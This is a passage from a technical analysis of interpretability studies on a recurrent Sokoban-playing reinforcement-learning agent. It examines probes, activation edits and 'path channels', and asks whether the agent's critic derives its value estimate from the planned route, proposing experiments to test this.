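The number of steps doesn't fully determine the value when several boxes are left, because the agent earns a reward for each box as it places it. Suppose the agent will finish a four-box level in 30 steps. If it places the first three boxes on steps 5, 10 and 15, the value is 4.85. If it places them on steps 24, 26 and 28, the value is 3.95.

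The most important outcome is whether the agent finishes the level. An impossible level is worth nearly 8 less than one the agent will finish in 20 steps. None of the seven probes that Taufeeque and colleagues describe predicts whether the agent will finish.

### Reading and editing the planned moves

Both groups trained per-square probes to predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off each square. In Bush and colleagues' network, the probe on the best layer reached a macro F1 of about 0.93. The same kind of probe scored about 0.25 on the raw board, or 0.52 when its input also included the surrounding squares.

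Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on the hard levels, where the agent can't succeed by greedily pushing the nearest box. They then edited the hidden state along each probe's direction and checked whether the agent's behavior changed to match:

| Probe | F1 | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
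| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent often resisted an edit that would have pushed a box against a wall and left it stuck there. For the best-case column, the researchers therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without ruining the level. They also searched for the edit strength with the largest effect, since weak edits did nothing and very strong ones made the agent act randomly.

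The next-target probe comes closest to testing which outcome the agent expects, and it did worst on every measure. Its F1 of 54.3 may not reflect a prediction. A probe that marked every empty target as the next one would never miss the real one, and with four empty targets it would be right about one in four, for an F1 of 40. Over equal numbers of steps with four, three, two and one empty targets, its F1 would be 57. A probe could therefore reach the published score by detecting which targets are currently empty. The equivalent rule for boxes would also score 57, so the next-box probe's 74.2 is better evidence of a prediction.

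The network may have no separate representation of the next target that could be edited. If it stores a route for each box, the target is wherever the route ends. Changing the activations at one target square would leave the rest of the route leading to the old target, and the network could use that to undo the edit. Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar with the box-direction edits. When they stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it.

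Bush and colleagues were much more successful at changing the agent's own route, but they made the task easier. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the hidden state to make the agent take the long one. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route. Until the agent had made its first move on the long route, they also added the direction of that move. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases for the agent's route and in 56.2% to 80.6% for a box's route. Edits of similar size along random directions worked in at most about a third of cases.

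On the hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and the agent's movements depended largely on where the boxes had to go. But in a simple level with two equally good paths, their agent-direction edits did control which path the agent took.

Bush and colleagues' levels would make a good test of the critic. The long route leads to the same place as the short one, so an accurate value should fall only by the amount the extra steps reduce the return. Bush and colleagues recorded whether the agent took the long route, but not the critic's value.

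In some of the examples, the planned outcome also changes without any editing. In several levels, the decoded plan at first sent two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them to a different target after a few more passes through the network. If the critic uses the plan, its value should change then if the new target is further away, but not otherwise.

### Reading the value

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the critic's own output. The ranges cover different layers:

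| Input to the probe | R² |
|---|---|
| All 6,400 activations in a layer | 97.7% to 99.7% |
| The layer's activations averaged over the board | 95.2% to 99.5% |
| The activations at a single square | 41.0% to 79.2% |

The first row is unsurprising, at least for the final layer, because that layer feeds the value head. The second row is more informative, because averaging discards the positions. If ten squares are active, the average is the same whether they lead to the top-left target or the bottom-right one. So the probe can predict nearly all the variation in the value without information about where any box is going.

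The average preserves how many squares are active. If a channel's activation is 1 on each planned square and 0 elsewhere, its average over the 100 squares is the number of planned squares divided by 100. This fits Taufeeque and colleagues' suspicion that the probes count the squares the agent will step on. They say this number almost fully determines the value, which is reasonable when the agent is about to finish a level. If it has ten squares to cross and one box left, it needs roughly ten steps, and the value is about 7.49.

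But the count can't be the whole explanation. When the agent detects that a level has become impossible, it walks in circles until time runs out. It then has only a few squares left to step on, just as it does when it is about to win, but the correct value is around −3 instead of 10. These cases are common in the probe's data, because the agent fails most of the hard levels and its failures run to the time limit. If the probe predicts the value as well as reported, it must also use some sign that the level is lost. The count also includes each square only once, so it is lower than the number of steps when the agent has to double back.

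The researchers left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then. A critic that only counted the plan's squares would do worst in these steps. A half-formed plan has few squares, so the critic would output too high a value at the start and lower it as the plan grew.

The probe could also use time, since the value tends to rise toward the end of a level that the agent goes on to solve. A later study of the same network lists one channel whose activations along the outer walls increase steadily through the episode, and another with a square that may track either the value or the time. A probe on averaged activations could use signals like these without counting anything.

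A probe on a single square can predict much of the value for the whole board, even when that square is far from any route. This is probably because the network computes the average and maximum of each channel and feeds a combination of them back to every square. Each square can therefore contain a summary of the whole board, so a high probe score for one square doesn't mean that it stores the value of a particular plan.

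Taufeeque and colleagues looked for separate values for rival plans by inspecting the single-square predictions by eye, and found no sign of them. The thinking time the agent needed also did not track the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

The value probe was a weak test of how the agent's planned moves relate to its value. In each state, every square had the critic's output for the whole board as its label. Training therefore pushed the probe to ignore differences between squares, even though those differences would distinguish one plan from another. A better test would force the agent along each route in turn, record the return, and train a probe to predict that return from the activations on the route.

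### Channels that contain the path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan can be read from the same trained network without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels. For example, one path channel is active at each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. Others mark the agent's own moves or combine several directions. The remaining 37 channels mark targets, the next action and other features, or have no clear meaning.

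Some path channels mainly predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others mainly predict moves ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network plan two different pushes from the same square. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one.

To test the classification, the researchers erased what each chosen channel carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current observation. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6% when they did it to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 others. The difference isn't only due to the number of channels, because doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The agent evidently needs the path channels to solve levels, but the experiment doesn't show whether the critic needs them.

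They also edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the best-case scores of the earlier probes:

| What the researchers edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% (± 2.1) |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% (± 2.5) |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% (± 2.1) |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% (± 0.7) |
| Channels that pool the next action over the board | 99.7% (± 0.2) |

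According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This is plausible, but the box figures are weak evidence for it because their error ranges overlap. The gap for the agent's moves is much larger, although other differences between the two kinds of edit could contribute to it. Removing the suspect channels from the probe and repeating its edits would test the explanation directly.

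### Does the critic count the path?

The path-channel study says the critic likely computes its value by counting the active squares in the path channels. This claim is stronger than the earlier one, which was only about the value probes. It is a conjecture, since the study states it in a single sentence and reports no experiment on it.

Bush and colleagues tried to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a whole layer's activations, and did only a little better than with the raw board. This indirectly suggests that the network stores where things will move rather than when each action will happen. A critic that discounts the final reward needs to know how far off it is, and the length of the planned path is an obvious estimate. The short-term and long-term channels could add rough timing information.

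A direct test would edit the path and record the value before the agent moves. Suppose one box is left, the planned route takes ten steps, and each active square stands for one step. Three possible critics would then respond differently:

| Edit to the path channels | Counts active squares | Follows the connected route | Ignores these channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.49 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| Replace the route with a 20-step route to the same target | 4.65 | 4.65 | 7.49 |
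| Replace it with a ten-step route to another target | 7.49 | 7.49 | 7.49 |
| Add five active squares away from the route | 5.96 | 7.49 | 7.49 |

The 20-step route tests whether the value depends on the path at all, and the stray squares test whether the critic counts squares. The route to another target checks the edit itself. If the value changes with that route, either the edit has disturbed something else or the critic responds to the choice of target.

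Two controls would help, and neither should produce these changes. One is to make random edits of the same size. The other is to edit the channels that pool the next action, which almost always changes the move but leaves the planned route in place.

The timing of the edit matters because the network keeps revising its plan. If the researcher edits an early pass, later passes may undo the change before it reaches the value head. The network may also undo the change on the next move, in which case the agent loses very little and the critic's value should hardly change. The researcher should therefore edit in a route that the agent will stick to. Editing the final layer on the last pass leaves no later pass to undo the change before the value is computed, but it only tests how the layer of 256 units and the value head use the path.

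The weights may be enough for that last stage. The 256-unit layer has a separate weight for every channel at every square, so it can treat squares differently. A researcher could calculate, for each square, how much the value changes when a path channel becomes slightly more active there. If the critic is counting, the value should fall by about the same amount for every square.

Another test needs no editing. Both groups gave the agent "thinking steps", in which the network runs but the agent doesn't move, so the board stays the same. The decoded plan becomes longer and more accurate during these steps. A researcher could record the value at each step and check whether it falls as the planned route gets longer. This would only show a correlation, but the visible board couldn't explain it, because any change in the value would have to come from the network's memory.

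Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. A 2026 follow-up, *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, tested how many layers agents inspired by the DRC need. The best recurrent agent had four layers, while the best one without recurrence had eight and still earned less reward. Shallower recurrent agents seem to make up for planning less per move by continuing to plan over the next few moves. This is evidence about how the plan forms, but it doesn't show whether the critic uses it.

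### The path channels as an internal value function

Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the path channels act as a value function separate from the critic. Specifically, they compare the channels to a Q function, which gives the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. An activation at a given square in a "push right" channel would then represent how good it is to push the box right from that square.

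The network starts routes at the boxes and at the targets, and its weights extend them square by square until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it so that another can take its place. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the one with the stronger activation remains. Information about whether a path works thus travels back along it to the point where the agent has to choose, much as reward information does in temporal-difference learning.

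The network uses the negative activations to reject routes. When the researchers made these activations positive in cases where a planned move was about to fade, this stopped the move from fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in the short-term channels.

Rejecting blocked routes doesn't require an estimate of reward, since a simple path-finding program can do it by spreading "reachable" and "blocked" markers across a map. If the activations were values in the ordinary sense, they should be lower for longer routes, because each extra step carries a penalty of 0.1 and delays the final reward. The researchers acknowledge that the activations are not lower for longer routes. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner.

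They demonstrated this in a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They filled in most of both routes in the network's starting memory. When they left two squares missing from each route, the network chose the longer one. When they left three missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. If this was the last box and each square took one step, the long route would be worth about 6.5 and the short one about 8.5, so in the first test the way the activations spread led the network to choose the worse route. The competition between directions is also biased. In one level with two equally good routes, stronger weights for "down" than for "right" determined the choice.

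Taufeeque and colleagues treat the missing step cost as a harmless difference between the network's learned values and its training reward. They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The evidence fits a more modest description equally well, in which the path channels contain the actor's plan and activation strength helps determine which plan the agent keeps. Under either description, the channels are not the critic, and their activations do not estimate discounted reward.

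The level with two routes could also show whether the critic's value depends on the route the actor has chosen. The board looks the same in both versions, and only the starting memory differs. Once the network has settled on a route, a critic that uses the path should output about 6.5 in one version and 8.5 in the other. A critic that uses only the visible board should output the same value in both, even when the agent starts along the longer route.
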